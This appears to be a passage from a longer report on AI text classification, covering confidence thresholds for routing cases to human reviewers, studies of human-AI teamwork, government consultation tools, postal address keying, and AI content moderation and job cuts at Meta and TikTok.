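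In the largest trial, too, nobody timed people assigning themes from scratch. For the Department for Work and Pensions, 125 people checked Consult's themes for 87,738 answers about disability benefits. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, reports a median checking time of 19 seconds per answer. Answers that took 10 to 20 seconds to check had 33 words on average, which most adults can read in about 8 seconds. Someone working by hand would have to read the same words, so checking every answer can save only the time it takes to choose the themes.

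Other parts of the job can take longer than the checking. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) describe a trial with the Scottish government in which the median check took 23 seconds, but agreeing the list of themes beforehand was tiring and slow. The reviewers still had to label 14 percent of answers "Other", partly because the list was incomplete. *Insights*, the Incubator's catalogue of its evaluations, describes a consultation with 800 responses in which officials identified the themes faster but had to read every response anyway to write the report.

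The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that the department's own tool saves 50 to 70 percent of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation. Analysing the answers by hand typically takes over half of the budget. If the share is 60 percent and the tool does that part for a tenth of the cost, the whole job becomes 54 percent cheaper (0.6 × 0.9). If the tool were free, the saving would be 60 percent. Larger consultations save more because reviewing the themes, writing the report and managing the project cost about the same as before. The department also treats checking individual labels as optional and has people focus on the list of themes and the final report.

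The widely reported savings are projections. The Department for Transport expects to save £1.5 million to £4 million a year if it uses the tool for all of its roughly 55 annual consultations. Highways Magazine reports that these are "opportunity cost" savings, meaning staff time that the department can use for other work. The government hopes that Consult will save 75,000 days of work a year across all departments, worth £20 million. This estimate, about 125 days per consultation, is based on the tool replacing manual analysis everywhere.

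The government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* also mentions early tests in which Consult was 400 times cheaper than existing methods, which cost up to £100,000 per consultation. A 400th of £100,000 is £250, about the price of the water run, so the comparison may have counted only the model's fees. The 22 hours of checking would add about £700 at the government's own cost per day. Consult would then still be about 100 times cheaper, not counting the cost of agreeing the themes and writing the report.

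### What cheap labels make possible

When each label costs a fraction of a cent, an organisation can afford to label every case. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends drawing up themes from 100 to 200 responses. Analysts sometimes label only a sample of the responses to a large consultation, whereas the department's tool processes all of them.

Classifying every response instead of a sample adds little for common opinions, because a random sample of 1,000 already gives the share of people who hold one to within about 3 percentage points. It is much more useful for rare ones. If 250 of 50,000 responses mention the same dangerous junction, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five of them, while a good model can find most of the 250. Whether the additional volume creates enough work to preserve jobs depends on demand, which a later section discusses.

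Using a model to label every case removes sampling error but not the model's own errors, so an agency still needs experts to label a random sample to correct its estimates. That sample can stay the same size as the number of cases grows.

Faster classification also lets analysts start later. Because the reading takes so long, they often draw up their themes before a consultation closes and may miss new ones in late responses. The Department for Work and Pensions still drew up its themes before its consultation closed, but later than usual. After it closed, a reviewer checked 200 answers to each of the 17 questions, and Consult's labels matched the reviewer's at least as well as before.

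Cheap labels matter most when the categories change. If human coders add a category halfway through a project, someone has to reread everything already coded. When its injury codes changed, BLS converted the old labels rather than recode the reports. Recoding one year's 300,000 reports by hand would have taken about 25,000 hours. At the prices in Haman's test, a language model could relabel that many short texts for $7 to $31. The Bureau's long lists of codes would make each request more expensive, but even at 100 times the price, the total would be about $3,000 or less.

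The model would have to be accurate enough, which people would have to check by labeling a new test sample. Rerunning a model also makes it easy to keep changing the categories until the result looks right. Baumann and colleagues found a similar problem with the choice of models and prompts. An agency that relabels its old records should therefore keep the earlier labels and publish both versions.

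## How cases are divided between the model and people

Checking every label uses up much of the time that a model saves, so many employers have people check only the doubtful cases. The usual arrangement has four steps:

1. The model reads a case and returns a label with a probability, such as "fall, 0.93".
2. A program compares the probability with the *confidence threshold*. If the probability is higher, the label goes into the records and nobody looks at it.
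3. If the probability is lower, the case joins a queue for a person, who often sees the model's suggestion and accepts or changes it.
4. Staff add the person's decisions to the training data from time to time and retrain the model.

The fourth step helps most when something new appears, as COVID-19 did in the injury reports of 2020. But a model that learns only from the queue will keep making errors on labels it gives a high probability. If a classifier has learned that "sanitation worker" always means a rubbish collector and gives that code a probability of 0.95, no one will see those reports. Somebody therefore also has to check a random sample of the labels accepted without review.

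### Choosing the threshold

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims. A wrong label costs E to put right, a human review costs h, and the reviewer is right with probability q. If the model's label is right with probability p, the expected costs are:

model decides: (1 − p) × E

person decides: h + (1 − q) × E

The model is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second. Dividing both by E and rearranging gives the rule that the model should decide alone when

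p > q − h/E

The table below shows how the threshold changes with the cost of an error when a review costs $1 and the reviewer is right 90 percent of the time. The last two columns give the expected cost of a claim when the model's probability is 0.80.

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Model decides | Person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.70 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| $20 | 0.85 | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| $100 | 0.89 | $20.00 | $11.00 |

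The threshold never rises above q, the reviewers' accuracy, however expensive the error. If an insurer's reviewers are 90 percent accurate but it requires 99 percent certainty from the model, it pays people to review some claims that the model would classify more accurately. If an error costs only $1, the threshold is below zero and no review is worth the money.

Chow derived the original rule for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). As given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the rule is that a classifier should decline to decide when the highest probability it assigns to any class is at or below 1 − c, where c is the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of an error. When the reviewer is imperfect, c equals h/E + (1 − q), which gives the threshold above.

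Different errors often have different costs, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out a more general rule that takes this into account. The system calculates the expected cost of each possible label and chooses the lowest, unless sending the case to a person would cost less. Suppose a model gives a post a 10 percent chance of being a threat, leaving a threat online costs $100 and removing a harmless post costs $5. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of $10, and removing it has an expected cost of $4.50. If a review costs $1 and the reviewer misjudges 10 percent of threats and 10 percent of harmless posts, the expected cost of sending the post to a person is $2.45, including the reviewer's errors. The post should therefore go to a person, even though the model gives it a 90 percent chance of being harmless.

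Few organisations know what an error costs them, but they can set a target for accuracy, have people label a sample, and look for the lowest threshold at which the accepted labels meet the target. *RadAnnotate* (2026) did this for software that labels the findings in radiology reports. At a strict setting, it accepted 140 of 255 reports automatically and left 115 to people. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) takes the same approach to the general problem. It automates as much as possible while controlling the error rate among the released answers, and works out how much expert checking this takes. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If 95 of 100 checked labels are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 89 to 98 percent.

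*Sem-Detect* (2026) describes software that classifies peer reviews as written by a person or an AI, a task in which a false accusation is worse than a missed case. With a threshold of 0.80, the software classified 79 percent of the reviews automatically, and 94.7 percent of those classifications were correct.

### When the rule's assumptions fail

Chow's rule assumes that the model's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90 percent of the labels with a probability of 0.9 are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category.

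Language models' stated confidence is often badly calibrated, and calibration varies between models. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared three models that labelled teaching material. GPT-4o never gave a confidence above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have sent every case to a person. Gemini Flash gave over 91 percent of its labels a confidence of 0.7 or more, and its scores below 0.9 were almost useless for telling good labels from bad ones. Claude Opus's confidence was informative over its whole range.

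Even a model built to give calibrated scores can be overconfident. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) set a modest standard for one such model, that labels with a confidence of 0.9 or more should be right at least 85 percent of the time on a typical task. They were right about 82 percent of the time, even with a task on empathy left out. If an error costs $20 and a review costs $1, many of those labels should have gone to a person, but all of them would pass a threshold of 0.85.

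An analyst can fix much of this with a sample of human labels. The analyst groups the cases by the model's stated probability, counts how often the model was right in each group, and uses that share in place of the stated probability. In the radiology study, an adjustment of this kind cut automatic acceptance by 20 percent at one setting and raised the accepted labels' score from 0.865 to 0.890. The analyst has to redo the correction when the model or the mix of cases changes.

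The second assumption, that the model costs almost nothing, usually holds for short texts. A higher cost doesn't change the threshold, because the money is spent before the model produces a probability, but it can make the model not worth using. If a model costs 10 cents per long document and only 5 percent of documents clear the threshold, it saves 5 cents of reviewing for every 10 cents spent.

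The third assumption, that the reviewer is equally accurate on every case, is probably the weakest. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, even specialists often disagreed on the texts that the models found hard. If the insurer's reviewers are right only 75 percent of the time on the cases in the queue, the threshold for a $20 error is 0.70. The 0.85 threshold, which is based on their average accuracy, would send them too many claims. The exception is a reviewer who can get information the model can't, for example by calling the employer, as BLS's coders do.

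Some systems divide the work by category for this reason. The verifier in *Agreement Is Not Quality* consistently preferred the language models' labels for 12 codes and the human coders' labels for 15 others.

### Sending cases to people when two algorithms disagree

Disagreement between two classifiers can also identify doubtful cases. *A practical tool for public health surveillance* (2015) applied this to 15,000 descriptions of injuries from workers' compensation claims. Two programs used naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, to predict the type of event from the words in each description. If they disagreed or their predictions were weak, the description went to a person.

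People reviewed 4,853 descriptions (32 percent), and overall accuracy was 87 percent. If that figure counts every manual code as correct, the machine coded about 81 percent of the other descriptions correctly. Precision was high even for rare events such as needle sticks. Two years later, BLS's neural network was almost as accurate on event codes at this level of detail without any human review, though it was tested on different reports and against different reference labels.

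Agreement is informative because two classifiers are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Suppose each is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 64 percent of cases and both are wrong on 4 percent, so when they agree, they are right at least 94 percent of the time (64 / 68). The benefit can disappear if they learned from the same flawed labels. *TRAE* (2026) uses a modern version of this approach, in which several language models label companies' environmental and social disclosures. The models' stated confidence was a much better guide to accuracy when they all agreed on the label, and best when their confidence was also at least 0.90.

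When two people normally judge each case, a model can replace one of them on the easier cases. In *Machine learning to assist risk-of-bias assessments in systematic reviews*, models judged whether a clinical trial's design could have distorted its result. For 33 to 38 percent of articles, their stated certainty was at least as high as a human reviewer's, and the paper suggests that one person is enough for those. The models' accuracy on these articles was mostly between 80 and 84 percent, a little below the 87 percent their stated certainty implied.

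### People who see the machine's answer

In all these systems, the person reviewing a case may look at the model's suggestion before deciding. For classification, the person and the model together usually do no better than the better of the two alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of people or AI alone. For tasks with a fixed set of options, the shortfall was 0.27.

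The result depended on which side was stronger. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One experiment found both patterns with the same kind of participants and the same screen layout:

| Task | People alone (%) | AI alone (%) | Together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
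| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers per step, so some errors must remain. But the two analyses reached the same conclusion with almost no studies in common.

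Neither analysis is a fair test of the threshold arrangement. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision on every case. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the work, and their average result was slightly positive but could be due to chance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work to some extent, though the researchers warn that other differences between the studies could explain this.

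Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested the division of cases directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. People recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. GPT-4o, without web access, gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following it. In between, they did better than the AI, and at 0.50 they were right 62 percent of the time. This matches the threshold rule for a free review (h = 0), where the model should decide whenever it is more likely to be right than the reviewer. The second stage used new participants to compare several ways of dividing the work. The time is an average over all statements, including those that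 no person saw.

| Who decides | Accuracy (%) | Human time per statement (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9 | 48 |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3 | 45 |
| AI | 73.3 | 0 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7 | 16 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9 | 20 |

Letting the AI alone decide the cases where its confidence was high raised accuracy by 2.6 points and cut people's working time by more than half. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining cases brought almost no further benefit.

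People relied on the AI too much in some ways and too little in others. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 0.50 probability of being true. But they also trusted their own impressions too much, and 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false were true. Seeing the right answer after every statement did not correct this. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, had found tentative signs that such feedback helps.

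The participants were amateurs, and professionals may differ. An earlier experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. The best arrangement was still similar, with most cases going either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

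Better models leave less for people to do. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026 with web access, would cut the share of statements that should go to people from 45.5 to 13.9 percent. The accuracy that people add, compared with full automation, would fall proportionally more, from 2.3 points to 0.4, because people would be only slightly better than the model on most of the remaining cases. The calculation assumes that people perform as they did in 2024. Of 20 remaining model errors that the researchers checked, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference labels.

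### Harder cases and less practice

People take longer per case when they handle only the doubtful ones. *RadAnnotate* estimates that its software cut the time for 255 reports from 510 to 230 minutes, but it assumes that every report takes two minutes. The reports left for people are the difficult ones, and if they took three minutes each, the remaining work would take 345 minutes and the saving would be 32 percent instead of 55. Quotas based on the old average would therefore not allow enough time for the harder cases.

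Beginners also learned the codebook from the easy cases. A new coder whose first report is a "firefighter/paramedic" has nothing to compare it with. Experienced staff may lose speed and judgement too, and an agency would then have nobody ready when something like COVID-19 appears and people need to code every report. It is unclear how serious this problem is. The fact-checking experiment took a typical participant 44 minutes, which is far too short for anyone to lose a skill, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 estimates do not show how working with AI affects skills over time.

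### Thirty years of reading addresses

The US Postal Service has divided cases between machines and people since 1994. When a sorting machine cannot read an address, it sends a picture to a *remote encoding centre*, where a worker called a keyer types in what is missing. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) reports that the Postal Service opened 55 centres within three years and expected the first, in Salt Lake City, to last only ten years. By 2014, the Salt Lake City centre was the only one left.

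| | Centres | Staff | Images per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | 55 | about 32,000 at one time | 19 billion (1997) |
| 2015 | 1 | more than 1,600 | 2 billion |
| 2022 | 1 | about 870 | about 1.1 billion |
| 2024 | 1 | more than 730 | about 0.8 billion |

The figures for 2022 come from The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' union magazine, and those for 2024 from USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). Both give images per day, and the table shows these figures multiplied by 365.

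Machines read fewer than half of the addresses in the 1990s and about 99 percent by 2024. People also sent far fewer handwritten letters, so better machines were not the only reason employees had fewer images to handle. From 2015 to 2024, each employee handled roughly 1.2 million images a year, and staff numbers fell about as fast as the number of images.

The keyers' work got harder. Barbara Batin, the Salt Lake City centre's manager, told The Postal Record that the machines took the easier mail and left images that needed a little more time. Keyers process an image about every four seconds, and the centre tests their speed and accuracy twice a week. Nobody can work out some addresses, such as an envelope marked only "Grandma".

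The last centre survived partly by taking on other work. In 2015, computers could read 99 percent of letters but only 80 percent of packages, so keyers moved on to parcels. They also took on change-of-address forms and customs declarations, and have tagged images for training AI. The centre was hiring in 2016 and wanted 100 more keyers in 2022, but its staff still shrank over the period, so hiring at such a workplace may only replace people who leave.

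When a centre closed, what happened to workers depended on their contracts. The North Carolina broadcaster WRAL reported that the Postal Service would transfer more than 50 regular postal workers from one closing centre to other sites. The Postal Service laid off the others, whom it had never counted as full-time employees because the centre was supposed to be temporary.

Canada Post looked at the American system and instead asked customers to print their addresses. Changing the input can remove hard cases that would be expensive to solve even with a better model or a better reviewer.

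### Where the law requires a person

Some laws require human involvement no matter how confident the model is. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain about decisions such as the removal of a post. Under Article 20(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

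The duty covers complaints only, so a platform may still remove the post automatically at first. The paragraph also sets no minimum time that a person must spend on a complaint and no limit on how much of the work software may do. Still, complaints bring in cases that a threshold misses. If a model wrongly gives a joke a 0.98 probability of breaking the rules and removes it, the joke never reaches the queue, but the person who wrote it may object.

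Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to decisions about individuals in any field. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic loan refusal is the standard example. Article 22 does not cover coding an injury report for national statistics, because the coding does not affect the worker.

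An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive data.

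An employer cannot always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone click "approve". In a 2023 case about the credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that automatically producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

The GDPR may soon change. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed on their position on simplifying the GDPR and other digital laws. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

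## Content moderators and data labellers

Content moderators decide whether posts, videos and ads break a platform's rules. Data labellers, also called annotators, sort texts and images into categories so that companies can train and test AI models. Most of the jobs described so far mix classification with other work, but these two consist almost entirely of it. If software that classifies well can eliminate whole jobs, these are likely to be the first.

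Moderators have long worked alongside software because platforms are too large for people to check every post. TikTok removed 184.0 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5 percent of everything uploaded, according to IT-Online. That implies about 37 billion uploads in three months, and watching each for six seconds would take more than 100,000 full-time moderators. Older software handled the obvious cases and passed doubtful ones to people, but language models are now taking over the doubtful ones too.

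### Meta's accuracy claims

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced on 19 March 2026 that it would move more of its moderation to new AI systems over the next few years. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes them as tools built on large language models. According to Meta (2026), in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The company says they work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, and that it previously covered around 80 languages.

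To illustrate the solicitation result, suppose the review teams caught 100 such posts and wrongly removed 20 harmless ones. If "mistakes" means wrong removals, the AI would have caught 200 and wrongly removed fewer than 8. Its precision would be above 96 percent, compared with 83 percent for the teams, and its recall would be twice as high. Lowering a confidence threshold alone can't produce that result.

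But Meta does not say whether the AI and the teams judged the same posts. Software can scan many more posts than people can, so it may catch more violations even if it judges individual posts no better than they do. Meta also does not define "mistake", which could mean a wrong removal, a missed violation or both.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives a little more detail. Meta compares the AI's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and deploys a system only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods. Unlike BLS, which published the test design and the results for each type of code when it tested its injury classifier against experts, Meta has published no test design, sample sizes or results by language. It also doesn't report how often its experienced reviewers agree with each other, so outsiders can't tell how much better than a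 person a model could be.

By mid-2026 Meta was reporting much smaller gains. On average, it said, its new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. These averages are probably a better guide than the March figures, which covered a few areas where the AI had done well. A 10 percent increase can still leave a lot of harmful material online. If people found 60 of every 100 violating posts, the AI would find 66 and miss 34.

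An AI can make fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall and still make more in some languages. Suppose human reviewers judge 5 percent of posts wrongly in every language, while the AI judges 4 percent wrongly in the languages that make up 90 percent of posts and 7.5 percent wrongly in the rest. The AI's overall error rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 4.35 percent, which is 13 percent lower than the human rate, but users who post in the smaller languages would see 50 percent more mistakes. There is no evidence that Meta's systems behave like this, but its published figures are compatible with it.

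Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrong removals across all its moderation at less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Most of that content breaks no rule, so the rate can be low even if many removals are wrong. For 300 billion posts, a rate just under 0.1 percent would mean almost 300 million wrong removals. If Meta removed 0.4 percent of posts in total, almost a quarter of its removals would be wrong. Accuracy has the same weakness when a category is rare. A user whose post was removed would learn more from the share of removals that were mistakes.

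Meta estimates how common violations are by having reviewers label a sample of what users see, so the estimates depend on who labels the sample. On Instagram, the estimated share of views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta attributes the increase to changes in its reviewers' training and workflow, not to any change in what people posted. It now plans to use AI for these measurements too. If the models that label the sample miss the same kinds of violations as the models that remove posts, Meta's estimates will be too low.

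### What Meta has put into use

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a June 2026 Financial Times report that language models had replaced roughly half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company planned to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year.

These figures describe review work, and the number of reviewers may change by a different amount. Social Media Today (2026) described the same news as a plan to replace staff with AI tools and concluded that AI would soon make virtually all content decisions. The 90 percent target covers only some types of content, and the remaining cases are likely to be slow. Suppose 100 requests take people an average of a minute each. If AI handles the 50 easiest and the others need a minute and a half each, people still work 75 minutes, so their hours fall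 by a quarter. If AI handles 90 and the last 10 need two minutes each, hours fall by 80 percent. Most of the effect on jobs would therefore come in the second stage, which Meta planned for late 2026.

Meta's shift from human reviewers to AI moderation would save billions of dollars a year and help pay for its investment in AI, according to the Financial Times' sources. Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites quality. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the first people to lose work are employees of outside contractors whose contracts Meta does not renew. These contractors have included the consulting firm Accenture. Meta had also announced in the spring that it would cut about a tenth of its own workforce, some 8,000 people, though these cuts went well beyond moderation. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from Australia's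 RMIT University, reports that Meta's decisions put more than a thousand jobs at risk in Dublin, including 720 at a contractor that does moderation and AI training.

According to heise, Meta trained the models that replace its reviewers partly on decisions the reviewers had made in appeals. Such decisions go out of date faster than old injury codes because slang, scams and code words keep changing. A company with few reviewers also produces few new labels for training its models.

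Meta has also changed models, telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. But it quoted the same two averages in June, July and November, and in November called them the results of its "latest tests". Either the two models happened to produce identical gains or the figures do not describe every model in use.

### Complaints from Meta's staff and users

In November 2026, Meta employees gave The Guardian a very different account. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their view that the AI often removed legitimate posts and handled nuance badly, particularly outside English. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Others described "skeleton teams". Summaries of the Guardian's article differ on whether these teams had lost or kept half to two thirds of their staff,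 so the loss was between a third and two thirds.

Meta cited its averages in reply and said that users can appeal. It called claims that it enforced its rules according to political affiliation "baseless". The anonymous employees work at a company that was cutting jobs like theirs, and Meta has an interest in defending its systems. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because an AI can be better on average but worse on political posts in Turkish.

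*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports a count by Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate. It can count only the takedowns it hears about, so some of the rise may come from more people reporting them. Differences in political events between the two years may also explain part of it.

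Wrongful account bans have drawn the most complaints from users. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells a New York Times report about Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged her accounts for fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, the company rejected her appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

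A Meta spokesman said the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a fair defence of the new models, but it doesn't explain what happened with the appeals. In March Meta had said that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts, but Hanson's experience suggests that users can find it hard to reach them.

Platforms correct many moderation mistakes when users appeal. In the EU, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The reversal rate covers decisions by both people and software across many platforms. It is not the error rate for all moderation, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. EU platforms must have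 qualified staff supervise complaints, and users who are still unhappy can go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which also hears complaints about harmful posts that a platform left up.

### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has closed or reduced one moderation team after another. The table gives the main rounds in Europe since the middle of 2025.

| Announced | Place | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
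| Mid-2025 | Germany | 150 |
| Mid-2025 | Netherlands | 300 |
| August 2025 | London | about 400 |
| July 2026 | Ireland | 667, partly offset by 320 new posts |

The German, Dutch and Irish figures come from *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026), which gives the London cut as 300. British sources mostly give around 400. The Irish cut was 40 percent of TikTok's staff in the country and fell mainly on the trust and safety department, which sets and enforces moderation policy for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026) gives the net loss as about 300. Weeks later, on 15 September, TikTok told Dublin staff about another round of layoffs (*Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs*, The Irish Times, 2026).

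Using TikTok's filings under EU law, Drecksler (2026) calculated in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that the company's total number of human moderators covering the EU fell 41 percent, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026. In the latest six months, users increased by 9 million and TikTok added 64 moderators, so the decline had stopped, at least until the Irish cuts. If the count includes people who cover the EU from elsewhere, as the wording of the filings suggests, moving jobs abroad cannot explain the fall.

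AI is only one of several reasons TikTok gives for the cuts. In a letter to British MPs in November 2025, it said the changes would make moderation faster and more effective "through the use of AI, third parties and specialist teams". It also planned to concentrate the work in fewer places. Its statement to The Straits Times on the July 2026 cuts, reported in *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026), mentions "centralising portions of our workforce" and new technology, but does not attribute the losses to AI. Some of the London work therefore probably went to people in other countries. Julio Miguel Franco, a TikTok moderator in Britain, told the campaign group Foxglove that the company wanted to send the jobs where it could pay less.

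The MPs wanted evidence that safety would not suffer. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports that TikTok described its analysis as favourable but did not share the data or the risk assessment behind it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said the company had "come up empty". TikTok replied that over 99 percent of the violating content it removed was taken down before anybody reported it. This figure leaves out violations that neither TikTok's software nor its users noticed, so it could stay the same even if the share of all violations that TikTok removes fell by half.

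### The dispute in London

TikTok announced the London cuts on 22 August 2025, seven days before moderators were due to vote on union recognition. Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* (2025) contrasts the announcement with a June press release promising more than 500 additional UK jobs, and with internal documents from May. According to those documents, TikTok planned to keep human moderation in London until at least the end of the year because some categories needed human judgement.

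About 400 TikTok moderators had lost their jobs by Christmas, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026). Three of them have brought an employment tribunal claim alleging unfair dismissal and breaches of trade union law. TikTok calls the claims "baseless". The Independent reported that TikTok told MPs in October 2025 that most of the affected staff were "not in front line moderation roles", but Foxglove says the company planned to end all moderation work in London.

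A second claim involves jobs that TikTok allegedly relabelled as AI work. Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months* (2026) describes four content quality analysts, who trained moderators overseas and checked their decisions. In September 2025 TikTok announced a team of "AI Data Operations Specialists" to replace the analysts and told them to apply. Foxglove says the job description was almost identical apart from an "AI element", although the analysts already used the company's AI tools. It also says every union member who applied was rejected, and the 11 analysts left without jobs were all union members.

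Foxglove supports the claimants, so its account is one side of a dispute that the tribunal has to settle. If the allegations are right, TikTok used AI as a pretext to dismiss people it already wanted to dismiss. If they are wrong, the timing was a coincidence, and the cuts were part of a restructuring that had already reached Berlin. Either way, it would be a mistake to count every London job cut as one that AI replaced.

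### How much of TikTok's moderation is automatic

TikTok's statistics suggest that people now do almost none of its moderation. Automated systems removed 80 percent of violating content when TikTok proposed an earlier round of UK job cuts in October 2024 (TBIJ, *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams*, 2024). By the second quarter of 2026, the share was over 97 percent of 188 million videos (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). In the EU, it was 94.1 percent of about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, according to a company filing reported by Social Media Today.

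Removals are a small part of what moderators do. If software made 94.1 percent of the EU removals, people made about 6.1 million in six months, or about 13 per working day for each of the 3,738 moderators. Foxglove says the London moderators looked at thousands of videos a day, with as little as six seconds for each. If EU moderators work at anything like that pace, nearly everything they watch stays up. They may also handle comments, ads and appeals, which the removal figure does not count. Software can therefore make 94 percent of removals while thousands of people still moderate full time, and that percentage is a poor guide to how many jobs better software will eliminate.

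The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Social Media Today quotes TikTok's statement that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", without saying who confirmed them. At that rate, the 98 million automatic removals in the following six months would include more than 2 million mistakes. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2 percent accuracy for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025. The two figures may well measure different things, since the earlier one does not refer specifically to automated decisions. If they do measure the same thing, the error rate tripled in half a year.

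TikTok's worldwide figures allow a rough check. The company reinstated 8.8 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, equal to 4.8 percent of the number it removed. That is twice the error rate that the 97.6 percent implies, although some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in earlier quarters, and the EU's error rate may differ from the rest of the world's. Wrong removals that nobody contested or rechecked would raise the rate further.

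### Data labellers

The work of content moderators and data labellers overlaps. A moderator who removes a video also creates a label that can train a model, and a labeller may spend the day classifying posts that a chatbot should refuse to write. The main difference is that a labeller's decisions do not directly affect users.

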